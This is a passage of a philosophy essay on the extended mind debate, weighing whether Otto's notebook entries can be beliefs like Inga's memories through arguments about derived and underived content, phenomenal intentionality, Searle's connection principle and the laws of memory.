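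Derived content must come from something else that has content, so our content can derive from natural selection only if natural selection has content. Dennett says that natural selection represents nothing. He also admits that it is embarrassing to derive our intentionality from genes, whose own intentionality seems to be only a manner of speaking, as when we call a lawn thirsty. *Defending Non-Derived Content* quotes this admission and adds that a person may be born with some representations, but that these are not representations for the genes, which do not use them.

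This is a strong reply. Suppose evolution has given babies an innate representation of faces. If neither genes nor natural selection has any content, this representation didn't get its content from anything that already had content, so its content is underived. Dennett's account of evolution would then explain where underived content comes from, rather than show that none exists.

Adams and Aizawa also consider the idea that language came before contentful thought. Vervet monkeys have different calls for predators above and below them. Perhaps such calls got their meaning from involuntary responses, and thoughts acquired content when creatures internalised a language that already had meaning. Adams and Aizawa answer that underived content would still exist, but in language. They suggest that theories of content meant for thoughts could be adapted to language.

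This is a correct reply to Dennett, but it shows that critics need more than the existence of underived content to make the case against Otto. His notebook entry is a sentence in English. If sentences of a natural language could have underived content, the entry might have it too, and critics could no longer rule it out as a belief because it is written in English. They therefore have to show that written words depend on thoughts for their meaning, as Fodor claimed.

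### Can natural selection pass on content?

Dennett argues that the intentionality of natural selection is more than a figure of speech. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but they spread because they pumped blood, so biologists say that there was selection *for* pumping. Dennett compares this with thought, where it also matters how a thing is described. George IV could wonder whether Scott was the author of *Waverley* without wondering whether Scott was Scott. Similarly, an enzyme that corrects copying errors in cells exists because it removed errors, and this is the description that matters, even though the enzyme has no idea what an error is.

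The comparison proves too little, because causal explanations in general depend on how we describe things. If a bridge collapses under a red lorry, it collapses because the lorry is heavy, not because it is red, but that doesn't mean the bridge has thoughts about weight. Similarly, hearts spread because they pump blood, but this is no evidence that natural selection involves any thought about pumping.

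Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, rejects this part of Dennett's view, although her own theory makes content depend on selection. She agrees that biologists would miss important patterns if they stopped talking about functions and purposes. But she thinks they don't need to speak of nature's beliefs or reasoning, because nothing in natural selection resembles either. In her view, only nature's creatures represent purposes.

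One of Dennett's own examples supports her. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the eggs contain rivals for food, but the cuckoo has no idea of this reason, and Dennett adds that it is "nowhere represented in the fledgling, or anywhere else". The robot's states could derive their content from its builder's thoughts about staying alive until 2401. Natural selection may give a state content, as Millikan's theory implies, but it has no thoughts from which that content could be derived.

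Nanay (2006) also challenges the comparison in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*. He points out that a feature isn't derived just because something outside it partly explains it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. The claim that a computer's intentionality is derived is stronger. It means that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer's states are supposed to do. Nanay doubts that natural selection is enough to explain the functions of minds.

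One of Nanay's reasons comes from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who holds that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful trait. The other dies, and the one with the trait has a daughter who inherits it. According to Sober, the daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, and the death of the other offspring doesn't help explain it. The philosopher Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain such traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Nanay has argued against Sober too, so he uses this dispute only to show that Dennett relies on a controversial claim.

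Nanay's other reason is that the evolutionary explanation of functions may be circular. A heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured earlier hearts for doing so. This explanation works only if today's heart belongs to the same type as the earlier ones. Shape can't define the type, because a badly malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent isn't enough either, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and a wing is not a foreleg. If we define the type by its function, we assume what we wanted to explain.

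We may be able to avoid the circle by grouping limbs by descent and by what selection favoured their ancestors for doing. An eagle's wing comes from a line of limbs that selection favoured for flying, and we can state this fact about its ancestors without assuming that this particular wing has any function. If the circle can't be avoided, the objection counts against Millikan's theory as much as against Dennett's argument, since her theory also relies on selection to fix what mental states are supposed to do. Critics of Otto who want an evolutionary explanation of Inga's underived content therefore can't accept the objection. They do better to argue that natural selection has no content to pass on.

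### Is there a deeper fact about meaning?

Even if Inga's thoughts have underived content, Dennett can deny that there is always a fact about what that content is. He uses the example of a frog that snaps at flies but will also swallow a lead pellet. The frog has made a mistake if the signal from its eye means that there is a fly, but not if the signal means only that something small and dark is moving. We can eliminate every error by interpreting the signal broadly enough.

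Dennett thinks that we choose between interpretations by asking what a signal is for, and that when more than one answer has good support, there is no further fact to discover. He uses the word "glug" to make the same point about people. A community uses it for an explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. Its members then come across acetylene, a related gas, and call it glug too. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done shows whether the word means methane or any gas of that family. Dennett concludes that their belief is indeterminate on this point.

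Dennett counts Millikan among his allies because they agree that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean. But Millikan argues that he confuses a lack of evidence with a lack of facts. It may be hard to find out what selection favoured a mechanism for, but the mechanism's history may still give that question a definite answer.

Millikan also denies that interpretation comes first. Dennett holds that we treat something as having beliefs because its behaviour fits a rational pattern. Millikan asks why a small sample of such behaviour should lead us to expect more of it. Suppose the visible corner of a sheet of paper has marks that match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, we can expect an animal to go on behaving sensibly because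 we assume that selection or learning has shaped it to do so. That history explains the behaviour, which the rational pattern only describes.

Millikan allows that some states may lack a precise content. She denies that the frog's signal means a dark spot on the retina, because such a spot plays no part in explaining how the frog gets fed. But there may be no principled way to choose between "fly" and "food for frogs" as the signal's content. Other states may be equivocal because of how they arose. A man who has met identical twins and taken them for one person may have a single thought about both of them.

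Millikan thinks that this kind of indeterminacy is local. It would spread through the whole mind if the meaning of each concept depended on its connections with many others, as some philosophers have held, because one could then reinterpret them all together. She rejects that theory of meaning and sees nothing like it in natural selection.

Her reply is compatible with Dennett being right about glug and perhaps about the traveller among the strange horses, but it still gives good grounds for resisting his general conclusion. A few uncertain cases don't show that Inga's memory of the museum has content only because someone interprets it. They also don't establish a difference between her and Otto, since how definite a content is doesn't settle whether it is derived.

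### Beisecker's grades of originality

Like Dennett, Beisecker (2006) rejects any gulf between supposedly genuine thinkers and the rest of creation. But in *Dennett's Overlooked Originality*, he argues that Dennett dismisses original intentionality too quickly. He thinks the notion can distinguish grades of mentality, and that an account of the mind that uses it can still be recognisably Dennett's.

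Dennett's examples suggest why such a notion might be useful. His vending machine does nothing to settle what its state means, and the cuckoo doesn't know why it rolls the eggs out. But the robot in the supermarket may have worked out its rule about milk for itself, and it may drop the rule if it finds that the rule doesn't save money. Dennett writes that the more such a robot contributes to its own design, the greater its claim to be the author of its own meanings. A system could be original in this sense and still owe its existence to an engineer or to natural selection.

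Originality of this kind would come in degrees and belong to a whole system, since a single state doesn't revise its own rules. Otto chooses what to write down and can correct an entry that has sent him to the wrong street. Inga can change her mind in the same way, though the physical trace of her memory doesn't change itself any more than the ink does. So critics who accepted this notion of originality would need another way to show that Otto's entry is not a belief. They could still say that Inga's memory trace has underived content, but this would be a separate claim about vehicles.

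### Menary's charge

Menary again argues that how an item gets its content shouldn't decide whether it is cognitive, so he doesn't need to show that all content is derived. In his example, someone thinks that the Harbour Bridge looks beautiful in the morning sunlight and then says so. The thought and the remark have the same content, as Adams and Aizawa concede, so Menary sees no reason to count only the thought as cognitive.

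The distinction between derived and underived content still matters to a theory of meaning, because of Fodor's point that records depend on thoughts. Similarly, anyone explaining where moonlight comes from needs to know that it is reflected sunlight. But the comparison also supports Menary, because people can still read by moonlight. Critics need to explain why content that comes through convention can't play the role of a belief.

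Menary adds that the person might say the sentence about the bridge silently to herself before saying it aloud. He infers that, for Adams and Aizawa, this silent sentence isn't part of her thinking, because it is in English and so has only derived content. He finds this absurd. If they make an exception for sentences in the head, he wants them to give a reason other than location.

Their reason could be the same as for the imagined circles, that a mental representation of a conventional sign may get its content in some natural way. As with the circles, this more easily explains how the inner sentence represents the sounds of English than how it represents the bridge. Menary thinks the inner sentence has the public meaning of its words, whatever caused it and whatever it is made of.

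Menary also argues that natural theories of content explain too little. They may explain how a bee's dance directs other bees to nectar, but he says that none of the available theories can explain how a brain state comes to mean *pi*, or how someone can believe that Superman is the strongest man in the world without believing this of Clark Kent. He suggests that thoughts like these inherit their content from sentences of public language. He reports that Adams and Aizawa concede that natural theories might yield only a very thin sort of content, with public systems of representation supplying the rest.

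Menary cites research on arithmetic by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues as evidence that psychologists ignore the distinction between derived and underived content. On Dehaene's model, people inherit an intuitive sense of quantity that is continuous and approximate. Learning number words and numerals, which are arbitrary cultural symbols, makes this sense precise and gives people step-by-step methods for exact calculation. Menary takes the model to show that people think in a conventional system of symbols they have internalised. He also cites Fodor, who wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if some arithmetic consisted in applying memorised rules to public number symbols, as when a child carries the 2. Menary argues, in what he considers a decisive objection, that if cognition never involved derived content, Adams and Aizawa would have to deny that such research is about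 cognition.

The appeal to Dehaene's model is less decisive than it may seem. The model describes what people gain by learning symbols, but it doesn't explain what gives the resulting brain states their content, so both sides can accept it. Adams and Aizawa can reply, as they did about mental images of cars, that a mental state may exist because of a human invention without getting its content from convention. A child may have a brain state for exactly seven only because people invented numerals, but nobody has agreed that this brain state will stand for seven.

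But the reply depends on a theory that nobody has yet supplied. Adams and Aizawa need there to be natural conditions that make a brain state stand for exactly seven, or for pi, independently of the meanings of public symbols. If there are no such conditions, some ordinary thoughts have partly derived content. Inga's memory may be one of them, because the street she remembers has a number for a name.

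## Do unconscious memories in the head have underived content?

Before Inga thinks of the museum, her memory of its address is stored in her brain without her being aware of it. Critics who deny that Otto's notebook contains his beliefs assume that this unconscious memory already has underived content. Adams and Aizawa have some reason to assume this, since they hold that cognition can occur without consciousness, and none of the theories of content they mention requires a state to be conscious. But on at least one of those theories, Dretske's, a memory of the address that Inga has never acted on has no better claim to underived content than an entry Otto has never used.

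The assumption faces a more general threat from philosophers who think that underived content comes only from conscious experience.

### Why experience might fix content

Philosophers call this view phenomenal intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes weak, moderate and strong versions. On the weak version, experience gives some states their content, but other states may have content unrelated to consciousness. Inga's dormant memory could then have underived content, and the view would pose no problem for the critics. On the moderate version, which most defenders accept, experience constitutes some content, and all other content comes at least partly from it. On the strong version, experience constitutes all content.

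The main motivation for the view is that causal relations seem to leave content indeterminate. Suppose a woman thinks that rabbits have tails. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so whatever has causal relations with the one has them with the other. It is hard to see how such relations could make her thought be about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts, an alternative that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. Turner (2021), in *The extended mind argument against phenomenal intentionality*, quotes an illustration by David Bourget and Angela Mendelovici, in which a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth still couldn't tell which of the two we represent.

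Horgan and Tienson (2002) think the woman herself can tell, because having the one thought is a different experience from having the other. They argue that the difference goes beyond the words that run through her head, since people also have conscious thoughts without words. For example, a cook talking to a friend about philosophy may reach for a tool she can't see, aware of where it is. Even when there are words, understanding them affects the experience. Someone who knows a language experiences a sentence in it differently from someone who doesn't, and one person can hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about guests or about trips.

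These examples make a good case that understanding has a feel, but they are weaker evidence that the feel gives the thought its content, since the experiences may differ because the contents do. Experience may also leave part of a thought's content undetermined. Horgan and Tienson imagine a person and a double with exactly the same experiences, who both seem to see a picture hanging crooked. Each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there. But the two are looking at different pictures, and Horgan and Tienson accept that in one sense this gives their perceptions different truth conditions. Similarly, experience alone might not determine that Inga is thinking about the museum in New York rather than an exact copy elsewhere.

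A dormant memory raises a harder problem, because having a memory without recalling it involves no experience. If only experience can make content determinate, Inga's memory can have determinate content only if experiences she isn't having help to determine it.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle proposed that unconscious states get their content through their connection with possible conscious ones. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel quotes his claim that "every unconscious intentional state is at least potentially conscious", which Searle calls the connection principle. Searle's argument starts from the fact that a thought always presents its object in a particular way, which he calls its aspectual shape. Someone may want water without wanting H2O, though the same glass would satisfy both desires. Searle thinks that facts about behaviour and neurons can't settle which of these a person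 wants, and that there are no other facts about the desire while it is unconscious. He concludes that an unconscious desire can be a desire for water only because of its connection with a possible conscious desire for water.

Adams and Aizawa can't easily use this principle to support their claim about Inga. Part of their evidence comes from the hypotheses that listeners form about the structure of "The horse raced past the barn fell." Searle's principle implies that these hypotheses have no underived content if listeners could never become conscious of them. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, a commentary on Searle, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such processes count as mental. But the question matters for Adams and Aizawa's argument, because they rely on what psychologists study to show that cognition involves underived content.

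The principle also makes it hard to explain how an unconscious thought could cause anything by virtue of being a thought. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, reads Searle as treating unconscious states as dispositions to produce conscious ones. Prata argues that if aspectual shape doesn't exist in objective phenomena, as Searle's argument requires, there can be no unconscious mental causation. Inga's memory would then help her get to the museum only as a pattern of neurons, just as Otto's notebook entry helps him only as a pattern of ink until he reads it.

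### From Inga's memory to Otto's entry

If phenomenal intentionality is correct, the contrast between Inga and Otto is in doubt:

1. Only conscious states have underived content.
2. Inga's memory of the address isn't conscious until she recalls it.
3. So until then, her memory has no underived content. (From 1 and 2.)
4. If it has content before then, it has it because of a link with conscious states.
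5. Otto's entry also has a link with conscious states, since he consciously thinks that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it.
6. So having such a link doesn't distinguish Inga's memory from Otto's entry. (From 4 and 5.)

Critics can answer with the narrower sense of "derived" from Aizawa's reply to Fisher, in which a memory could take its content from possible experiences without having derived content. This answer still distinguishes Inga from Otto, but critics would no longer be requiring that a belief have content of its own. They would let a belief take its content from experience but not from convention, and they would have to explain why only convention disqualifies it.

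Whether even this answer works depends on the link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three accounts of how a standing belief might get its content from conscious states:

- **Dispositions.** On Searle's account, a standing belief is a disposition to have conscious states and takes its content from the states it would bring about.
- **Functional relations.** Brian Loar, and Horgan and Tienson, hold that it gets its content from its functional relations to conscious states.
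- **Interpretation.** Kriegel and Adam Pautz hold that its content is a matter of how an ideally rational interpreter would interpret it. In Kriegel's version, the conscious states that matter belong to this possible interpreter.

None of these accounts clearly excludes the notebook. Otto is disposed to think of 53rd Street when he looks in it. The entry is there because he once consciously accepted the address, and it will affect what he consciously thinks later. An ideal interpreter might also credit him with the belief, since Clark and Chalmers argue that it makes sense of what he does. Kriegel's account is especially awkward for the critics because it makes the content of Inga's dormant memory depend on interpretation, which is part of what made Otto's entry derived.

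Other defenders of phenomenal intentionality, including Galen Strawson, Mendelovici and David Pitt, deny that standing beliefs have any content of this secondary sort. On their view, Inga's dormant memory has no content at all unless it has some experience of its own.

### What could separate the two links?

Searle's principle suggests one difference between Inga's memory and Otto's entry. Inga can bring her memory to mind, so the memory itself seems able to become conscious, while Otto's ink can only cause a conscious thought. But Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that this idea is very hard to state. If an unconscious state needs only to have a content that some conscious state could also have, the principle is too weak to trouble the psychologists Searle is criticising, because a linguist can consciously think about a grammatical rule that speakers are supposed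 to follow unconsciously. Otto's entry would also meet this condition. If Searle instead means that the very same state must be able to become conscious, Otto's entry fails, but Fodor and Lepore find this version implausible.

Fodor and Lepore's reason is that a state's effects change when it becomes conscious. A mental state's kind depends partly on its effects, and a state may not be able to change its kind and remain the same state. Their example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this position are often right about the word's first letter and number of syllables. On one explanation, the brain's representation of the word is active, but not active enough to be conscious. If it were conscious, it would have very different effects, so perhaps that unconscious state could never have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore call this a technical objection and admit that they don't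 know what to say about the example. They insist only that Searle's principle needs an answer.

Inga's case needs one too. If recalling the address creates a new state and leaves the stored pattern unchanged, the pattern never becomes conscious and only causes a conscious thought, as the ink in Otto's notebook does.

A clearer difference is that Otto has to see and understand English words to have the thought and Inga doesn't. Critics point to this difference when they appeal to convention. A defender of phenomenal intentionality still has to say why it matters, because the view explains a dormant memory's content by the conscious thoughts connected with it, and reading the entry gives Otto the same thought that remembering gives Inga. Having to see the words can't settle the matter alone, since Clark's Martians use their visual cortex to read text stored inside their heads.

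Jerome Wakefield gives the critics a more definite account in *Do Unconscious Mental States Exist?*. He agrees with Searle that unconscious content has to be defined in terms of conscious content, but he thinks the connection principle is not enough to give a state genuine content. On his account, an unconscious brain state has content if its natural function, meaning the effect that natural selection favoured, is to represent what some conscious content represents. If memory evolved to preserve what people consciously learn, Inga's memory of the address could qualify. Otto's entry wouldn't, because its function comes from Otto rather than from natural selection.

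This is the best way I know to separate the links on a consciousness-based view. But both links lead to the same conscious thought, so the difference between them comes from natural selection rather than experience.

 A critic who relies on it takes on the difficulties of evolutionary theories of content as well as those of phenomenal intentionality.

Sam Coleman suggests that the qualities that carry the content of experience can also exist unconsciously, which would remove the need for a link. If Inga's memory has these qualities while she is thinking of something else, it has underived content the whole time, and a page presumably doesn't. But we can't introspect the qualities of a memory we aren't recalling, so the suggestion needs other support.

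### An internalist version of the extended mind

Some philosophers who place experience at the centre of the mind would count the notebook as part of the mind. Horgan and Kriegel (2008), in *Phenomenal Intentionality Meets the Extended Mind*, argue that a strongly internalist, broadly Cartesian view of the mind is compatible with the letter of the extended mind thesis. Their argument depends on what they call an unusual but highly plausible view of what makes something mental.

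Someone can hold that experience depends only on what is in the head, and that other things count as mental because of their relation to experience. This view does not require those other things to be in the head. If Inga's dormant memory counts as mental because it is ready to produce a conscious thought, Otto's notebook entry may count for the same reason. The extended mind thesis would then be literally true, since something outside Otto's body would be part of the physical basis of one of his beliefs. But it would challenge the traditional picture less, because the notebook would belong to his mind only in the secondary way that dormant memories do.

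The first version of the thesis in Farkas's *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* (2012) is that the physical basis of mental features can lie outside the body, which she considers compatible with many views of the mind. The second concerns only standing states and what we take them to be. According to the IEET, a technology ethics institute, this version allows standing states to produce their conscious effects "in a somewhat different way" from normal beliefs. An internalist about experience can accept that too, so the disagreement about Otto becomes one about how much the way of producing those effects can differ.

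Bartlett, in *Whither internalism?*, also holds that internalism is entirely compatible with the extended mind. He argues that the two seem to conflict because of a bad definition of internalism, which most internalists have accepted.

### Turner's three claims

Turner thinks that phenomenal intentionality and extended minds don't fit together so well. He argues that these claims can't all be true:

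1. Minds extend into the environment.
2. Consciousness doesn't extend into the environment.
3. Phenomenal intentionality is correct.

If the first claim were only about standing beliefs, there would be no conflict, because Otto's entry could be part of his belief and owe its content to conscious thoughts in his head. Turner says standing beliefs have only derived content. He therefore takes the first claim to include some occurrent thoughts, which have underived content. If such a thought extends, and only conscious states have underived content, then a conscious state extends, which contradicts the second claim. Turner keeps the first two claims and rejects phenomenal intentionality.

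He bases the stronger first claim on Clark's idea of a self-stimulating loop, in which a system feeds its own output back into itself, as a turbo-driven engine does with its exhaust. Someone working through a calculation on paper writes a line and then reads it, which prompts the next step. Turner adds an example from Giovanna Colombetti and Tom Roberts, in which a teenager writes in her diary that her parents don't listen to her. Writing helps her work out what she thinks of them, and what she has written then influences her further judgement. Turner argues that her judgement extends into the diary and that, like any occurrent judgement, it has underived content.

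Robert Rupert would say that the diary merely helps her to think, because it can do nothing without her brain, while her brain could think without it. Clark defends the first claim by replying that some parts of the brain depend on others in the same one-sided way and still take part in thinking. This answers Rupert's point about dependence well, but it gives no positive reason to count the diary as part of the judgement.

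For the second claim, Turner uses an argument from Chalmers. Even Adams and Aizawa accept that a wired circuit like Diva's could be part of a mind, so Chalmers now reserves the term "extended" for cases in which a person perceives and acts on the outside item. He also thinks information is conscious only if it is directly available to guide speech and action generally. Information on a page must first pass through the eye and the visual cortex, so it is available only indirectly. If both requirements are right, no conscious state extends. Wheeler (2015), in *Extended Consciousness*, agrees that consciousness poses an extra problem for defenders of extended cognition.

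Some enactivists reply that perceptual experience extends, because perceiving involves active exploration of one's surroundings. Turner answers that his argument needs only the narrower claim that conscious judgements, beliefs and similar attitudes don't extend. He also doesn't need to rule out conscious states that extend through futuristic circuits, since he is concerned with what happens now.

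The best reply on behalf of phenomenal intentionality uses Turner's example. The teenager is presumably conscious of judging her parents, yet if Turner's first two claims are right, the judgement that extends into the diary is not conscious. So either she makes two judgements, one conscious and one not, or she makes a single conscious judgement in her head that the diary helps to shape. The second explanation is simpler and is consistent with phenomenal intentionality. Turner argues that defenders of phenomenal intentionality must treat all occurrent attitudes as conscious. If so, they have more reason to deny that anything unconscious in this case is an occurrent judgement.

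Turner also considers the objection that the extended mind thesis is about vehicles, not contents. Following Holger Lyre, he replies that a vehicle helps to determine content, so an outside vehicle does too, as in Twin Otto's case. But an outside item can help to determine what someone thinks without having underived content. For example, a road sign may determine which town a driver believes she is approaching, even though the sign's content is derived.

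### Gertler's narrow mind

In *Overextending the mind?*, Gertler (2007) accepts that Otto's records play a role relevantly like that of information stored in the brain, and she defends a modified version of the parity principle. But she concludes that the mind consists only of occurrent attitudes and experiences, so neither Otto's entry nor Inga's dormant memory is part of it.

Gertler gives her reasoning in a draft, *The Narrow Mind*. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's records as mental because the records play the same causal role as standing beliefs in the brain, which assumes that those standing beliefs are mental states. She thinks their conclusion has unacceptable consequences and that this assumption is at fault. Suppose Otto shares his notebook with his twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease and trusts every entry. They would share particular beliefs, and Ingo would have the same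 access to them as Otto. This conflicts with the common idea that each of us can know our own mind in a way that nobody else can. In another of her cases, Elsa once willingly gave a demon power over her thoughts, and he now controls what she thinks. Gertler argues that he meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions and so would be part of Elsa's mind. Yet he seems to be exactly the sort of thing Elsa is asking about when she wonders whether something outside her mind controls her thoughts.

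Elsa's case is the less convincing of the two. She agreed to let the demon choose her beliefs, but unlike Otto, who accepted the address, she never accepted the particular beliefs she was given. Clark and Chalmers could exclude her case by requiring past endorsement, the condition they were unsure about.

Gertler also argues that the notebook affects what Otto does only through the occurrent belief he forms when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street. The same reasoning applies to Inga's memory if it affects her walk only once she recalls it. But people often seem to act on what they know without thinking of it, as when someone takes the usual turning home while absorbed in conversation. If standing beliefs can guide behaviour directly, they have a larger role in behaviour than Gertler allows.

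Gertler's conclusion is hard to accept, because it implies that, strictly speaking, Inga has no belief about where the museum is until she thinks about it, and that a person in dreamless sleep believes nothing. Gertler softens this by saying that such states are mental in a derivative sense, because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thought. Clark and Chalmers object that her kind of view reduces the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states" and threatens its continuity over time. Gertler replies that cars can belong together because they come from the same factory, though the factory isn't one of them, and that a person's occurrent states can likewise belong together because they come from the same lasting organism. This explains what unites those states, but it puts most of what lasts about a person, including what she knows and cares about, outside her mind. It also raises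 the question of why Otto's notebook isn't part of his factory, since many of his thoughts come from it.

In a summary of *Overextending the mind*, Gertler says that she aims to show sceptics their best alternative, not to refute Clark and Chalmers conclusively. The alternative is a poor one for critics who rely on underived content, because they want to say that Inga has a belief that Otto lacks. But accepting phenomenal intentionality pushes them towards it. If every belief must have underived content, and only conscious states have it, Inga's dormant memory isn't a belief. To count it as one, they can drop the requirement, which removes their objection to Otto, or look for underived content that doesn't depend on consciousness.

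## Do the notebook's entries work enough like beliefs?

Even if a belief can have derived content, Otto's entry is a belief only if it does what a belief does. Clark and Chalmers think it does, because it guides him to 53rd Street just as Inga's memory guides her. Critics point to differences in how the entry and the memory work, apart from where their content comes from.

### The two-step account

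According to Clark, the most common reply to Otto's story is that before Otto opens the notebook, he believes only that the address is in it. This belief leads him to look, and looking gives him a new belief, that the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark calls this account the "Otto 2-step".

Clark and Chalmers answer that we could describe Inga in the same way, but nobody does, because she just uses her memory without relying on beliefs about it. Clark thinks Otto uses his notebook like this too, because he is so used to it that he turns to it automatically.

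Practice can make a tool this familiar, but Otto surely still has some beliefs about his notebook, and some of what he does is hard to explain without them. If he leaves it in a café, he goes back for it because he believes it is there and contains things he needs, whereas Inga never has to go back for her memory. Clark can accept this, since Otto may have beliefs about the notebook as well as beliefs stored in it. A belief about the notebook would explain why he returns to the café, while the stored belief about the museum would still explain why he walks to 53rd Street.

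The two-step account can also explain the walk, but Clark and Chalmers prefer their own explanation because it is simpler. Fodor objects in the London Review of Books that simplicity matters only when theories explain equally much, and he thinks theirs explains less.

Keith Butler, whom Clark quotes, objects that Otto has to look at something and Inga doesn't. Clark replies that if the notebook is part of Otto, reading it is more like introspection than perception. He admits that each side is in danger of begging the question. Martin Davies suggested to him that reading the notebook counts as perception because Otto can misread it. Clark answers that Inga can also retrieve a memory incorrectly.

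Butler also argues that Otto's brain, not his notebook, controls what he does. Clark has a good answer. Inga's stored memories don't make her decisions either, and if her mind included only whatever makes the final decision, most of what she knows would fall outside it.

### Fodor's regress

Fodor thinks that Clark and Chalmers explain less because Otto can't use his notebook without remembering that he has it and what it is for. If Inga also had to consult her memory, she would first have to remember that she remembered the address. To consult that memory she would need another one, and so on, and she would never get to the museum. So at least some of her memories must affect what she does without her consulting them. Fodor concludes in the London Review of Books that Otto goes through one more process than Inga.

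The regress rules out a memory made up entirely of records to consult, but it doesn't rule out having some memories of this kind. In his letter to the London Review of Books, Clark points out that people do consult representations inside their heads, as when someone imagines a long division and reads off the result. This doesn't start a regress, because she knows how to call up the image without consulting another one. Otto's habit of reaching for his notebook could stop the regress in the same way, because the habit is in his brain and he doesn't have to look it up.

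Fodor is still right that Otto's memory depends on his brain, while Inga's doesn't depend on any notebook, but some parts of the brain also depend on others in this one-sided way.

Clark uses Diva's circuit and the memory glasses, which briefly flash names, as examples of outside devices that help someone think without being consulted. He compares the glasses with a device that sends the same cue to the brain by wire. He presumes Fodor would count only the wired device as a genuine improvement to the wearer's mind, and he thinks this would be a mistake.

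The glasses suit Clark's purpose better than the notebook because they automatically supply the name when the wearer sees the face, whereas Otto has to open his notebook. But the flashed name may only help the wearer remember a name she already knows, in which case the glasses prompt a belief rather than contain one.

### The laws of memory

Besides underived content, Adams and Aizawa's mark of the cognitive requires certain kinds of causal processes. They think psychologists have found laws that describe these processes in the brain, and that notebooks don't obey them. Clark quotes their examples from human memory:

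- **Primacy.** People recall the first items on a list better than those in the middle.
- **Recency.** They also recall the last items better.
- **Chunking.** They recall more when they can group items into familiar units, as with the digits of a phone number.

The philosopher Robert Rupert uses similar evidence. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, describes two more effects, taken from Rupert and from Adams and Aizawa. One is the generation effect, in which people remember a pair of words better if they have made up their own connection between them. The other is that earlier learning can interfere with later learning, so someone who has learned to pair "apple" with "train" may find it harder to learn to pair "apple" with "lamp".

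In an experiment published in 1966, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz gave people lists of 15 words and asked them to recall as many as they could. When people started at once, they did best on words from the beginning of the list (primacy) and the end (recency). When they had to count aloud for 30 seconds first, they kept the advantage for the first words but lost it for the last ones. Glanzer and Cunitz explained this by two kinds of storage. The last words were still in short-term memory when the list ended, and counting pushed them out.

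If Otto copied the 15 words into his notebook, he could read all of them back after 30 seconds or after a year. The notebook would therefore show no recency effect, but this doesn't distinguish it from long-term memory, which holds Inga's standing belief about the museum, because the recency effect in this experiment came from short-term memory. The primacy effect is better evidence of a difference because it remained after the delay.

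### Higher-level regularities

Clark accepts that the two kinds of storage differ in detail, but replies that one science can cover things that work very differently. Geochemistry combines two sciences with different vocabularies and techniques, and the same mathematical laws describe the sizes of cities, the frequencies of words and avalanches in sandpiles. There may likewise be a description of storing, transforming and retrieving information that covers both Otto's brain and his notebook. Clark says only research can settle this.

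Adams and Aizawa answer that Clark has shown only that such regularities are possible. He hasn't produced one, and the available evidence suggests that brains and tools process information differently. A DVD player also processes information, but it can't recognise a face or understand a sentence. They also point out that a description can cover both brains and tools without describing cognition, as physics does.

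This is a fair criticism of the phrase "storage, transformation and retrieval", since the phrase would apply equally well to a filing cabinet. But Clark also makes a more specific claim, that the entry guides Otto's reasoning and behaviour as a belief would, and this claim doesn't depend on finding new laws.

The two sides also disagree about how similar the brain's processes are to one another. Clark suspects that they differ from one another as much as they differ from processes that involve tools. Seeing something consciously, for instance, may work quite differently from using vision to guide a hand. Adams and Aizawa reply that the brain can develop only a limited range of structures, whereas people can make tools out of anything. They add that even if the brain's processes were endlessly varied, they might still all differ from what happens in tools.

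Adams and Aizawa have the stronger case if the question is whether human memory forms a natural kind that excludes notebooks. But the word "belief" probably does not refer to such a kind. Clark imagines a Martian who is just like us except that its memory shows no recency effect or similar quirks. He says that denying it a memory would take us to "new heights of anthropocentrism and neurocentrism" (quoted in Wadham's *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*). This seems right. If Inga recalled the middle of a list as well as the beginning, nobody would conclude that she had no beliefs about where things are.

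### What should set the standard?

Wheeler thinks the argument from laws of memory rests on a misreading of the parity principle. The principle's test is whether we would call a process cognitive if it happened in the head, not whether it resembles what human brains already do. The notebook would fail if human memory set the standard, but the principle gives us no reason to use that standard.

Something else must then set it. Clark relies on our ordinary sense of what counts as thinking, which he thinks leaves quite open where thinking happens. Wheeler doubts this. He takes up an example of an architect whose drawings settle details of a building that she has never fully worked out in her head. If a protester had stolen the plans for Terminal 5 at Heathrow, people might have been outraged or pleased, but they would not have wondered where part of the architect's mind had gone. Wheeler infers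 that we ordinarily assume the mind is inside the skin.

He therefore wants a scientific theory of cognition that doesn't assume anything about where cognition happens. He thinks Adams and Aizawa are right to demand a mark of the cognitive but wrong about what it is. He doesn't offer his own in this paper, though he says that a memory, wherever it is, must be able to store and retrieve information in a way that is sensitive to context.

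Some defenders of extended minds don't rely on similarity between inner and outer contributions. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark's remark that the two are typically "highly distinct in nature" but closely integrated. Pen and paper, for example, help with arithmetic because they keep figures in place better than memory does. This is a plausible account of how people think with tools, but it gives little support to the claim about Otto's belief, because that claim relies on the notebook entry doing the same job as Inga's memory.

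### What the entry does while the notebook is closed

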